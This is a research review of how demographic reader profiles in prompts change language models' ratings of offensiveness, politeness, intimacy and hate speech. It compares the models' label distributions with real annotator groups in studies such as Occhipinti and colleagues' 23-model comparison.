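# Language models as simulated readers: how a stated reader profile changes their judgments of content, and how well they match real audiences

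## What a reader profile is and how a simulated reader is scored

A large language model can rate a text for offensiveness or politeness, much as a paid annotator would. The prompt can also ask it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 25-year-old woman, a conservative, or someone from East Asia. This description is the *reader profile*, and a model answering under one is a *simulated reader*. A *simulated audience*, or panel, is a set of simulated readers whose answers are pooled. The *reference group* is the real people whose answers are used to check the simulated ones. The *unconditioned judge* is the baseline, the same model doing the same task without a profile.

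Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a real Reddit comment whose writer finds some news both funny and sad, swears about it, hopes that certain laws will fall, and wants men to stop telling women what they can do with their bodies. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rated how offensive the comment was on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". With no profile in the prompt, the model put 52% of its probability on the fourth point and 40% on the third. With a one-line profile describing a man, the second point was the most likely, at 46%. With one describing a woman, the model put 84% on "not offensive at all". Four men and four women had rated the same comment, so the model's ratings can be checked against theirs. Its rating with the woman profile barely matched the women's.

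Simulated readers appeal mostly to people who would otherwise have to recruit real ones. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes recruiting annotators from every relevant group as costly, slow and sometimes impossible, especially for small groups. Content moderation faces the same difficulty, because the line between rude and hateful depends on who is reading. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) warns that a classifier trained on White annotators' labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian readers. Political campaigns are interested in testing messages, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. Survey researchers also have more modest uses in mind. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) mentions trying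 out a questionnaire before fielding it and filling in answers that real respondents left blank.

### Why readers disagree

Simulating readers from profiles assumes that people disagree about subjective texts and that the disagreement partly follows their background. Both assumptions are true, but the share of disagreement that follows background should be quantified.

The ratings of the Reddit comment above come from POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens's dataset. For its offensiveness part, they recruited 262 annotators from a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Each annotator rated 50 comments from 1 to 5, and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, where they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement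 expected by chance.

Some of that disagreement was related to the annotators' race and age. For the same comment, Black annotators gave ratings about 0.29 points higher than White annotators, and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or across education levels.

These differences are real but small compared with the overall spread. In a regression on the same ratings, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that the annotators' background explained 2.9% of the variance. The comment itself explained about another 29%, leaving about two thirds unexplained. Personality, moral beliefs and personal experience may account for part of the rest, but the dataset does not record them. Across ten annotation datasets, background explained between 0.5%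 and 10.6% of the variance. For comparison, Hu and Collier could explain 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012, although they used data on people's attitudes and habits as well as their demographics.

Their regression is linear and ignores interactions between attributes, so a more flexible model could predict ratings somewhat better from the same information. Still, a profile of age, gender, race and education helps little in predicting one person's rating of one comment. It may help more in predicting a group's average rating, because individual quirks tend to cancel out.

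### From profile to answer

A prompt can state a reader's profile in several forms. Occhipinti and colleagues put a line headed "Your Profile" above the question, with one clause per attribute, such as "You are 35 to 39 years old." The comment and five lettered options follow the question, and the prompt ends with the beginning of an answer, so the model's next output should be a letter. The prompt for the unconditioned judge is the same but omits the profile line.

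Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, asked in the third person how someone of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate the text. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, stated the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, as part of a short biography, or in a direct instruction to pretend to be a member. Amin and colleagues asked what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, which requires the model to estimate the responses of the whole group rather than simulate one member.

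The answer then has to come out of the model somehow. The obvious way is to let it write a label and take the label. The alternative uses the fact that a language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and, before each token, assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Researchers read off the log-probabilities ℓ of the five option letters, ignore all other tokens, and rescale:

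p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The result is a *label distribution*, the share of the model's probability that falls on each option. A group of people also has a label distribution, the share of the group that chose each option, so the two can be compared directly.

These probabilities may not match the answer a model would write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used opinion-survey questions to compare the most probable first letter with the answer the model went on to write. The two disagreed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% of the time for the largest. Chat models tend to begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. Occhipinti and colleagues avoided this by supplying the start of the answer, and the five letters then carried at least 96.7% of the next-token probability in every model they tested. However, they did not check the letters against freely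 written answers.

A *base model* is trained only to predict text, while an *instruction-tuned* model is trained further to follow instructions, which tends to concentrate its probability on one or two options. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that these probabilities can also be misleading. They told models a biased coin's chance of heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were far from the stated chance, but the same models did well when they wrote out thirty flips in a row or stated the percentages.

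The same thing happened with real opinion data. Meister and colleagues measured error as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the humans' shares for each option. GPT-4's error was 0.55 for its raw probabilities, 0.28 for its thirty written samples and 0.23 for its stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.36, so the raw probabilities were less accurate than a uniform guess, while the samples and stated percentages were more accurate.

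Ahnert and colleagues reached a similar view after comparing eight ways of getting answers from ten models, using 32 million simulated answers to political surveys in the US and Germany. Forcing the model to pick one valid option worked best for predicting individuals, asking it to state a distribution worked well for subgroups, and token probabilities often did worse. However, in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), log-probabilities gave the closest match in 10 of 24 settings after calibration against human data. The doubt therefore applies to raw token probabilities, and a poor score based on them may be partly due to how the answers were extracted.

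### Mean, distribution and person

A simulated reader can be used to predict a group's average answer, the spread of its answers, or the answer of one member. Accuracy on one of these is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

A group's average judgment is the easiest for a simulated reader to match. Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group in question, and asked models what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. For women, a single model estimate came about as close to the true percentage as the average of three to five women's labels.

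An estimate can be as accurate as the average of five people's labels and still be far off, because an average of so few labels is noisy. Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no, taken as an estimate of that 70%, has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging five women's answers reduces this to 0.042. A model that estimates 50% is off by twenty points, but its squared error is 0.04, slightly lower than the expected error from five women. The model may still be the better use of a budget that covers only one or two annotators per text, as is common.

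Spread is harder to get right, and simulated groups tend to err in two ways. *Exaggeration* means that a simulated group differs from other groups more than the real group does. *Flattening* means that its members differ from one another less than the real group's members do. Either error may not show up in a group's average. The Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found signs of both, as the synthetic respondents overstated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

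Some individuals cannot be predicted from any profile. The American election survey that Ahnert and colleagues used includes a strong Democrat from California who voted for Trump in 2016, and a strong Republican from Texas, extremely conservative, who voted for Clinton. A model that got these two right from their profiles would have to get a great many ordinary Democrats and Republicans wrong. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) also points out that a method can match the distribution of answers to every question in a survey and still fail to reproduce how one respondent's answers relate to each other.

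### The alignment score, worked through

The answers on a rating scale are ordered, so a score should account for how far a model's answer is from the human one. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a survey question that everybody answers with "a great deal". If one model always picks "a fair amount" and another always picks "not at all", a measure that only counts the probability placed on wrong answers gives both the same score, though the first is closer.

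The earth mover's distance (EMD) does not. It treats each distribution as piles of earth along the scale, and adds up how much earth has to move, and how many steps, to turn one into the other. Let P_k be the share of the model's probability on options 1 to k, and Q_k the share of the reference group that chose one of those options. The gap between them is the amount of earth that must cross the line between option k and the next one. For K options:

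EMD = Σ |P_k − Q_k|, for k = 1 to K−1

s = 1 − EMD / (K−1)

Δs = s with the profile − s without it, both against the same group

The *alignment score* s ranges from 0, when the model and the group sit at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they match perfectly. The *conditioning effect* Δs is the change in s when the model is given the profile. Santurkar and colleagues introduced the score for opinion surveys, and Occhipinti and colleagues applied it to text ratings.

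The table applies the formulas to the Reddit comment, with A for "not offensive at all" and E for "very offensive". The means are calculated using values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the five options.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | s with men | s with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (4 people) | 0 | .50 | .50 | 0 | 0 | .375 | – | .75 |
| Women (4 people) | .50 | 0 | .25 | 0 | .25 | .375 | .75 | – |
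| Unconditioned judge | .00 | .07 | .40 | .52 | .01 | .62 | .76 | .64 |
| Man profile | .12 | .46 | .28 | .13 | .01 | .36 | .91 | .80 |
| Woman profile | .84 | .13 | .02 | .01 | .00 | .05 | .67 | .67 |

The men's cumulative shares are 0, .5, 1 and 1, and the unconditioned judge's are 0, .07, .47 and .99. The gaps are 0, .43, .53 and .01, which add up to an EMD of .97, so s = 1 − .97/4, or about .76. With the man profile, the gaps shrink to .12, .08, .14 and .01, and s rises to .91. For the women, the EMD is 1.45 without the profile and 1.30 with it, so s rises only from about .64 to about .67.

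The men and women have the same mean but quite different distributions. The men cluster just below the middle, while the women split between the two ends. A judge scored on means alone would look equally close to both groups. Adding the woman profile made the judge's mean less accurate, moving it from .24 too high to .33 too low, but slightly improved s. With the profile, the judge also put 84% of the probability on an answer that only half the women gave, which is a small example of flattening.

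An s of .67 also doesn't mean "two-thirds right", because a judge with no idea, who would give all five options equal shares, would score .85 with these women. An equal split is never far from the answers of a group spread over the whole scale.

The groups are also small. With four people, every share has to be a multiple of 25%, and one person can decide the result. The published Δs for the woman profile is +.04, but it would have been +.41 if the woman who chose E had chosen A, and −.34 if one of the two women who chose A had chosen E. The published value therefore shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about women in general.

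Averaging over hundreds of comments removes much of this noise, but it does not remove the bias that small samples also cause. A handful of answers gives a more uneven distribution than the population has, and an uneven distribution is harder to match. Meister and colleagues found that even thirty answers drawn from the true distribution differ from it by an average total variation distance of 0.115. In the data of Occhipinti and colleagues, many comments have only one Black or Asian annotator, so the group's distribution is a single rating. Some of the difference in s between a large group and a small one may therefore be due only to the number of annotators. For that reason, Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their group comparisons with one randomly chosen rating per group. The bias affects Δs less because both of its terms use the same reference.

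### Four questions about a profile

A claim that a reader profile works can mean at least four things: that the profile changes the model's output, that it moves the output towards the group it names, that the model does better with the profile than without it, or that the profile predicts what people do.

Giving a model a reader profile can change many of its labels without making them much more accurate. Beck and colleagues gave profiles to 17 models on seven datasets and counted how often each model's label differed from the one it gave without a profile. In the most extreme cases, more than 80% of the labels changed. No text's label changed in every model, which suggests that much of the change had to do with the models rather than the readers. On the two datasets where Beck and colleagues knew the annotators' real profiles, accuracy rose by between one and four percentage points for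 the two models they report.

Testing whether the output moves towards the named group requires comparing groups, because a model could give every group the same rough estimate of how toxic people in general find a comment and still have a small error for each. Amin and colleagues therefore subtracted the model's estimate for one group from its estimate for another, comment by comment, and correlated the result with the real difference. For women against men, the best model's correlation was 0.34, and that of people estimating their own group's view was 0.27, a gap that was not statistically significant. For men against non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for the human estimates and only 0.05 to 0.08 for several models. On the Reddit comment, the real difference in means was zero, but the two profiles produced means of .36 and .05, which suggests exaggeration, though the real figure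 comes from only eight people.

Δs measures improvement over the unconditioned judge, and a profile can produce that improvement for reasons unrelated to the group. In the table, the man profile fits the women at .80, better than the woman profile does. The unconditioned judge had rated the comment too offensive, and the man profile lowered the rating moderately, which brought it closer to everybody's. Occhipinti and colleagues found the same mechanism across 23 models. A profile can also do worse than the baseline. In one of Hu and Collier's tests, GPT-4's predictions explained 56% of the variance in toxicity ratings without the annotators' profiles and 53% with them.

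Behaviour is a different target. A *stated response* is what people say they think or would do, and a *revealed response* is a record of what they did. Nearly all the reference data so far consist of stated responses. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which simulated consumers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys, on 57 surveys with 9,300 respondents. The surveys asked people how willing they would be to buy a product, but nobody checked what they bought.

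Simulated polls can be checked against election results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* did this for 14 races. The simulated polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for same-day averages of real polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that result. The real polls also had a large error, and a simulation that copied their respondents perfectly would have reproduced it. Clicks on headlines also record what readers did, and they avoid this problem because no one has to ask the readers anything.

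## Offensiveness, politeness and intimacy: 23 models compared with real annotators

One comment with eight raters can't show whether reader profiles work in general. Occhipinti and colleagues took that comment from a set of 7,210 texts: 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, 3,718 workplace emails rated for politeness and 1,992 tweets rated for intimacy. The 971 annotators gave 43,402 ratings, about six per text, and all reported their gender, age, race and education.

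The 23 models come from five open-weight families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3) and have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven are base models, eleven are their instruction-tuned counterparts, and one is available only in instruction-tuned form. Every model rated the texts without a profile, then with profiles that named one attribute (e.g. a Black reader) or two (e.g. a Black woman). This gave about 268,000 values of the conditioning effect Δs per model.

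They left out groups with too few annotators, including non-binary people, Hispanic people and people who had not finished high school. The results therefore don't cover some of the groups that are hardest to recruit.

### The default reader

Models given no profile matched White, college-educated annotators best. On average, s was .089 higher for White than for Black annotators in the base models and .047 higher in the instruction-tuned ones. A five-point scale has four steps, so a difference of .047 is the same as moving about 19% of the probability by one step. Between men and women, s differed by less than .01. Most base models came closest to the oldest annotators, and most instruction-tuned models came closest to the youngest.

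Part of the racial gap comes from the number of annotators. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one random rating per group and text, the gaps in the base models mostly closed, and a few reversed. In the instruction-tuned models, the racial gap shrank but remained in every model. It also remained under *mode accuracy*, which counts a model as correct only if its most probable option is the group's most common label. The drop from .089 to .047 is poor evidence that instruction tuning reduces racial bias, because the larger figure mostly reflected annotator counts.

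The models' closer agreement with college-educated annotators is less stable. All 12 instruction-tuned models showed it on politeness, but on offensiveness, nine of them were closest to annotators with a high school education or less.

Older and proprietary models also tend to rate more like White annotators than Black annotators by default. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested nine models on the same comments and emails, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured how far each model's single rating was from each group's average. For offensiveness, GPT-4's error was 0.22 points larger for Black than for White annotators on the five-point scale, and GPT-3.5's was 0.32 points larger. Six of the nine models were significantly closer to White annotators, while one small model was closer to Black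 annotators.

Most of the annotators were White, so those averages have the same problem with annotator counts. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by comparing models with individual ratings. The models' offensiveness ratings were still further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by 0.22 points for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Claude. Gender made no significant difference.

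Apart from the tweets, all of these results use one collection of comments and emails. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, without reader profiles, with 219,359 annotations from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Only the gap between White and Black annotators went in the same direction in every dataset. The models were closer to women in four datasets and closer to men in the fifth, so a study that used only one dataset could have reported a gender bias that another would contradict.

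Alipour and colleagues then asked what else might explain why a model agrees with some annotators more than others. A model's label matched an annotator's about 60% of the time. When they used gender, race and the dataset to predict whether the labels would match, the pseudo-R² was .015, where 0 means no predictive value. It rose to .213 when they added four factors: how much annotators disagreed about the text, how easily the annotator took offence compared with others, how closely the annotator agreed with their own group, and the label the annotator had chosen.

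Some of that rise was inevitable, because Alipour and colleagues computed all four factors from the labels the model was supposed to match, and no single label can match most annotators when they disagree. The extra factors also didn't explain the racial gap. With them included, the coefficient for Black annotators went from −.071 to −.118, and a coefficient of −.118 lowers a 60% chance of a match by about three percentage points. The default reader is therefore real, but an annotator's race predicts whether a model will agree with them much less well than the text does.

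### Who gains and who loses from a profile

Occhipinti and colleagues found that reader profiles helped base models more consistently than instruction-tuned ones. Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models, with an average Δs of +.014. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, they improved five, left two unchanged and made five worse, with an average Δs near zero.

That average combines opposite effects. In instruction-tuned models, profiles brought the ratings closer to those of White annotators, men, and people with a high school or college education, but further from those of Asian and Black annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The decline was largest for Black annotators (Δs = −.033), meaning that a model asked to rate as a Black reader matched Black readers less well than the same model with no profile.

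Profiles worsened the match mostly on offensiveness, where Δs was −.074 for Black annotators and −.035 for both Asian annotators and women. Adding a second attribute made the match worse still. For Black women, Δs was −.087, the largest loss in the study, equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step in the wrong direction. On intimacy, only Black annotators had a clear loss (−.018), and on politeness none of these groups had a loss.

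GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a different pattern. Sun and colleagues found that naming the group in the prompt had no significant effect on GPT-4's error for Black annotators on offensiveness, but increased it by 0.13 points on politeness. For Asian annotators, GPT-4 improved on both tasks. GPT-3.5 seemed to improve by 0.18 points for Black annotators on offensiveness, but this covers only the comments it rated, and 71% of its responses to that prompt were invalid, many of them probably refusals. GPT-4 always gave a valid answer. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but their results show that naming the group can increase error for different groups and tasks in different models.

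### Why the profiles miss

For each group, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the difference between the group's average rating and the average of all annotators with how much the group's profile changed the models' ratings. The table gives both on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the five-point scale is .25.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Base models' shift | Instruction-tuned models' shift | Politeness: real difference | Base models' shift | Instruction-tuned models' shift |
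|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −.018 | −.070 | −.026 | −.001 | +.054 | +.051 |
| Black | +.052 | +.005 | +.080 | +.028 | +.022 | +.003 |
| Asian | −.003 | −.031 | +.010 | −.027 | +.047 | +.029 |
| Men | +.006 | −.044 | −.004 | +.005 | +.027 | +.020 |
| Women | +.003 | −.026 | +.039 | +.001 | +.029 | +.009 |

Black annotators rated the comments .052 more offensive than annotators did overall. The Black profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by .080, about 50% more than the difference among real annotators. Women's ratings were almost the same as the overall ratings, but the woman profile raised the models' ratings by .039. Occhipinti and colleagues call these exaggerated differences a move towards a stereotype.

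They also conclude that the shifts are not reliably related to the group in the profile. That is true of the table as a whole, but the models do slightly better than this suggests. A shift can combine an effect common to every profile with one specific to the group, and subtracting one group's shift from another's removes the common effect. On offensiveness, Black annotators rated .070 higher than White annotators. The corresponding difference between profiles was .106 in the instruction-tuned models and .075 in the base models, which is close to the difference between the annotators.

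Asian annotators rated the emails .026 less polite than White annotators did, and the instruction-tuned models closely reproduced this difference, at .022. The match is easy to miss because the Asian and White profiles both raised the models' ratings. Black annotators rated the emails .029 more polite than White annotators did, but the models rated them .048 less polite with a Black profile than with a White one. So the profiles carry some information about groups, but a user can't tell in advance which differences the models will get right.

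The shared part of the shift explains most of the change in the alignment score. For each model and profile, Occhipinti and colleagues plotted the change in the average rating against Δs. On offensiveness the correlation was −0.93, meaning that the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the model's alignment fell. The correlation was still −0.92 among models given the same profile, so differences between the groups can't have produced it.

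As with the man profile on the Reddit comment, a profile's effect on alignment depends on the model's starting rating. If that rating is already too high, moving all of the model's probability up by a tenth of the scale lowers s by a tenth. Base models started too high and mostly moved down, towards the human ratings, while instruction-tuned models mostly moved up. The Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by .080 and lowered their alignment by .074, which suggests that almost all of the rise was in the wrong direction. Even without a profile, these models probably rated many of the comments at least as offensive as Black annotators did.

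Politeness looks like a success for the same reason. Without a profile, the models gave the emails an average of .38, while people gave them .58. Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which was the right direction here, so the correlation with Δs was +0.75. Only five of the 11 gender and race profiles moved the models in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. That count is a rough test, because several of the real differences are .003 or less, too small for their direction to mean much. Still, a profile that made the models more generous without describing the reader would have produced much of the same gain.

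Occhipinti and colleagues didn't test such a profile, but Schäfer and colleagues tested something close. They gave GPT-4o and Claude placebo profiles that listed a height, a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour. These profiles changed the ratings substantially, and some of the changes in offensiveness ratings were larger than those from demographic profiles. Schäfer and colleagues argue that the demographic profiles still had more systematic effects, because ratings didn't differ notably between one star sign or house number and another. A placebo in the 23-model study would have shown how much of the shared shift comes from describing any reader at all.

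The same distinction explains why larger models matched annotators better but didn't respond better to profiles. A model can misjudge the text, which makes its judgments wrong for every group, or it can misjudge how one group differs from the rest. Larger models make fewer mistakes of the first kind. Among the instruction-tuned models, s had a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and Δs was only 0.016. The largest gains from profiles were +0.041 and +0.044, in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen 3.

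Demographic information may still help predict ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, trained small classifiers on hate speech labels and gave them each annotator's education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality and parenthood. Their best classifier had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model that learned each annotator's labels without this information. However, they split the training and test data by text, so the same annotators could appear in both. With that many attributes, a profile may nearly identify one person, so some of the gain could come from learning individuals' habits. Still, the result suggests that the connection between background and ratings is easier to learn from labels than to get from a prompt.

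### Is instruction tuning to blame?

Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the uneven effects. Their best evidence is the 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, because the two models in each pair share their architecture and original training. With profiles, the base models matched every group better, while the instruction-tuned models matched some groups better and others worse.

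Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, with entropy at 92% of the maximum, compared with 27% for the instruction-tuned models. A nearly flat distribution might score better after almost any change, which could explain the base models' average gain of +.014. But their gain was larger, at +.032, under mode accuracy, which considers only the most probable option. The instruction-tuned average stayed near zero.

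The losses also remained when Occhipinti and colleagues resampled the models and annotators. The 95% interval was −.048 to −.020 for Black annotators over all tasks and −.132 to −.051 for Black women on offensiveness, so small annotator samples are unlikely to explain these losses.

A second prompt format put the profile in an interview, where the model's side of the conversation stated its own race or gender in the first person. The profile still improved base models' match with all 16 groups, but it worsened instruction-tuned models' match with all 16, including White annotators and men. For instruction-tuned models, the finding that profiles worsen the match with Black annotators therefore holds under both formats, but the finding that they improve it for the majority does not.

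The pairs are good evidence that instruction tuning changes the effect of a profile, but weaker evidence that base models represent the groups better. The base models started .077 behind in alignment, so they had more room to improve, and on offensiveness they improved largely by lowering ratings that were too high for everyone. The woman profile lowered their ratings by .026, even though women's ratings didn't differ from the average. On offensiveness, the base models got the difference between Black and White annotators nearly right, and they produced a smaller false difference between men and women than the instruction-tuned models did. On politeness, both kinds of model got the Black–White difference backwards. The base models also received the prompt as plain text, while the instruction-tuned models received it as a chat.

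Amin and colleagues found a related change in two of the same model families, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, when they asked the models what percentage of women would call a comment toxic. The base version of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma was off by an average of 0.9 percentage points in one direction, and the tuned version by 9.8. For the 14-billion-parameter Ministral, the figures were 1.7 and 9.2. However, the tuned versions' answers varied much less between attempts, and their total error for a single answer was lower. Amin and colleagues suggest that safety training may raise estimates of toxicity, which would fit the upward shift on offensiveness, but they couldn't isolate its effect.

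Comparing finished models can't show which part of the tuning matters. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) instead trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 models themselves, teaching them to prefer one of two answers to questions about everyday decisions, such as the individualist answer over the collectivist one. At first the models could give either answer when told to. As training went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the instruction said, even on topics left out of the training.

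Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. In most cases the model could no longer identify the answer that expressed the other view. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models only to recognise the matching answer, the models regained much of this ability, and their default preference mostly stayed the same.

This is good evidence that post-training *can* damage a model's ability to take another perspective, but it doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning does so for Black or female readers. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models on one side of one issue, whereas commercial tuning mixes many aims. Their models had to follow a stated principle, but a model given a reader profile must also work out what the group thinks.

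The kind of tuning also seems to matter. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) presents a post-training method meant to keep a model's answers varied and responsive to information in the prompt. It reports that ordinary instruction-tuned models struggled to adapt to such information, while base models did very well. Models trained with the new method had a lower prediction error than base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, although their accuracy was usually about the same. If these results carry over to reader profiles, current tuning methods would be the problem, and it could be fixed without giving up tuning. Nobody has yet run the 23-model comparison with models trained this way.

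The comparison has other limits. It covers only three kinds of English text and includes no proprietary models or models with more than 70 billion parameters. The ratings are public, so some may have been in the training data, which would make the models look better than they are. The scores also depend on raw token probabilities, a weakness that mode accuracy reduces but doesn't remove.

### When a model estimates a group better than people do

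Amin and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about models. They argue that a model can be the *better* choice for estimating a group's average view, even compared with members of the group. Their argument starts from the expected squared error of an average of k estimates:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the estimates' shared bias, V is how much individual estimates vary around it, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging more estimates shrinks only the last term.

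Labels from a group's own members have no bias (μ is zero) but a large variance V, while a model's answers have a small V but a bias that averaging repeated answers doesn't remove. The model is therefore more accurate than one person's label whenever its squared bias and variance add up to less than the disagreement within the group. Averaging more people's labels reduces their error until they are more accurate than the model, which is why the model roughly ties with three to five women's labels.

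People do worse when they guess what a group thinks than when they give their own opinion. They underestimated how many group members would find a comment toxic, and their errors grew when they guessed about a group they didn't belong to, especially when women guessed about men. The models' errors varied less across groups. This is a strong argument for using a model for anyone who can't recruit from the group and would otherwise ask whoever is available.

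The advantage shrinks for smaller groups. Amin and colleagues tested this on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations each rated for safety by more than 100 people. All 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to Black and Latino women with a college education. But several models did better on young men with a high school education or less than on young people in general, so how much a model has learned about a group seems to matter more than how specific the group is.

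Letting a model reason before answering could also make its estimates less accurate. For a comment that included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", a Qwen 3 model reasoned that non-binary people would mind the insult less because it was aimed at men. It estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but the real figure was 89%. The model focused on whom the comment targeted, although the task was to predict how people would react to its tone.

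These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Occhipinti and colleagues, because the two studies mostly measure different things. Amin and colleagues compare a model with a handful of people, while Occhipinti and colleagues compare a model with and without a profile. A model given a profile could easily beat four annotators and still have done better without it. Amin and colleagues also ask the model for a percentage directly and score only the average, which is easier than matching a whole distribution through token probabilities. Their comparison with human guesses covers gender, while Occhipinti and colleagues found the worst losses for Black annotators.

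Their results for women are harder to reconcile. Amin and colleagues' best models tracked the differences between women's and men's judgments about as well as people did, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that the woman profile created a difference that real annotators didn't show. The choice of texts may partly explain this. Amin and colleagues' comments were balanced by the group they targeted, which gives men and women more reason to disagree, while men's and women's judgments of the Reddit comments were almost the same on average.

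The measures also miss different errors. The correlations that Amin and colleagues report stay the same if a model adds a fixed amount to every prediction for women or doubles every difference, so they can't detect the exaggeration that Occhipinti and colleagues found. The average shifts can't show whether a model correctly predicts which comments women and men see differently. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other, and both results could be correct.

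One experiment would do much to reconcile the two studies. Researchers could ask a model what percentage of people in general would call a comment toxic, then ask the same about Black women, and compare both estimates with the ratings of a large sample of Black women. If the second estimate were no closer than the first, the model would be a good estimator of general public opinion, and naming the group would not have made it more accurate.

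## Hate speech: the label a simulated reader gives and the words it cites

The experiments described so far mostly recorded only ratings, and a rating can be right for the wrong reasons. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) also asked simulated readers which words led to their label. The answers help show whether a profile changes how a model reads a post or only how strictly the model labels it.

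The posts come from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and the majority decided the label. For posts that the majority called offensive or hateful, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. These words, called the post's *rationale*, averaged between five and six per post.

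Mathew and colleagues recorded which group each post attacked, but they report nothing about the annotators' backgrounds. HateXplain can therefore show how closely a simulated reader's judgments match the majority judgment of three unknown annotators, but not whether a simulated Muslim or a simulated 65-year-old judges posts as real ones do.

Yang and colleagues sampled 500 posts, of which 301 were normal, 75 offensive and 124 hate speech. Three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B) judged them without a profile and then under 21 profiles, each naming one attribute: an age, gender, education level, race, religion, political view or degree of loneliness. Under each profile, the models were told to take on that person's perspective, think aloud in character, and then give a label and a list of words. Without a profile, they also reasoned before answering but were not told to play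 a part. The study had no placebo profile, so it can't show how much role-play alone changes the answers.

The table gives three scores. *Label error* is the average distance between the model's label and the majority label, counting normal as 0, offensive as 1 and hate speech as 2. *Macro-F1* is the F1 score averaged over the three labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. *Token F1* combines precision and recall for the cited words. If annotators highlighted five words and the model cites four words, including three of those five, precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and token F1 is .67.

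| | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-Medium | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error, no profile | .643 | .717 | .588 |
| Label error, best profile | .561 (Black) | .551 (atheist) | .587 (not lonely) |
| Macro-F1, no profile | .488 | .456 | .509 |
| Macro-F1, average of profiles | .484 | .459 | .438 |
| Token F1, no profile | .696 | .661 | .677 |
| Token F1, average of profiles | .692 | .646 | .662 |

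### Better labels from less flagging

Most of the 21 profiles reduced Mistral's label error, 11 of them significantly. For Qwen, 16 profiles significantly increased the error, and the best one only tied with the model given no profile. The profiles changed GPT-OSS least.

All three models flagged too much, with or without a profile. GPT-OSS labelled more than half of the offensive posts as hate speech under almost every profile, while Mistral and Qwen often called normal posts offensive. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports a similar problem in three datasets other than HateXplain, where GPT-4o, without any profile, flagged harmless comments as toxic.

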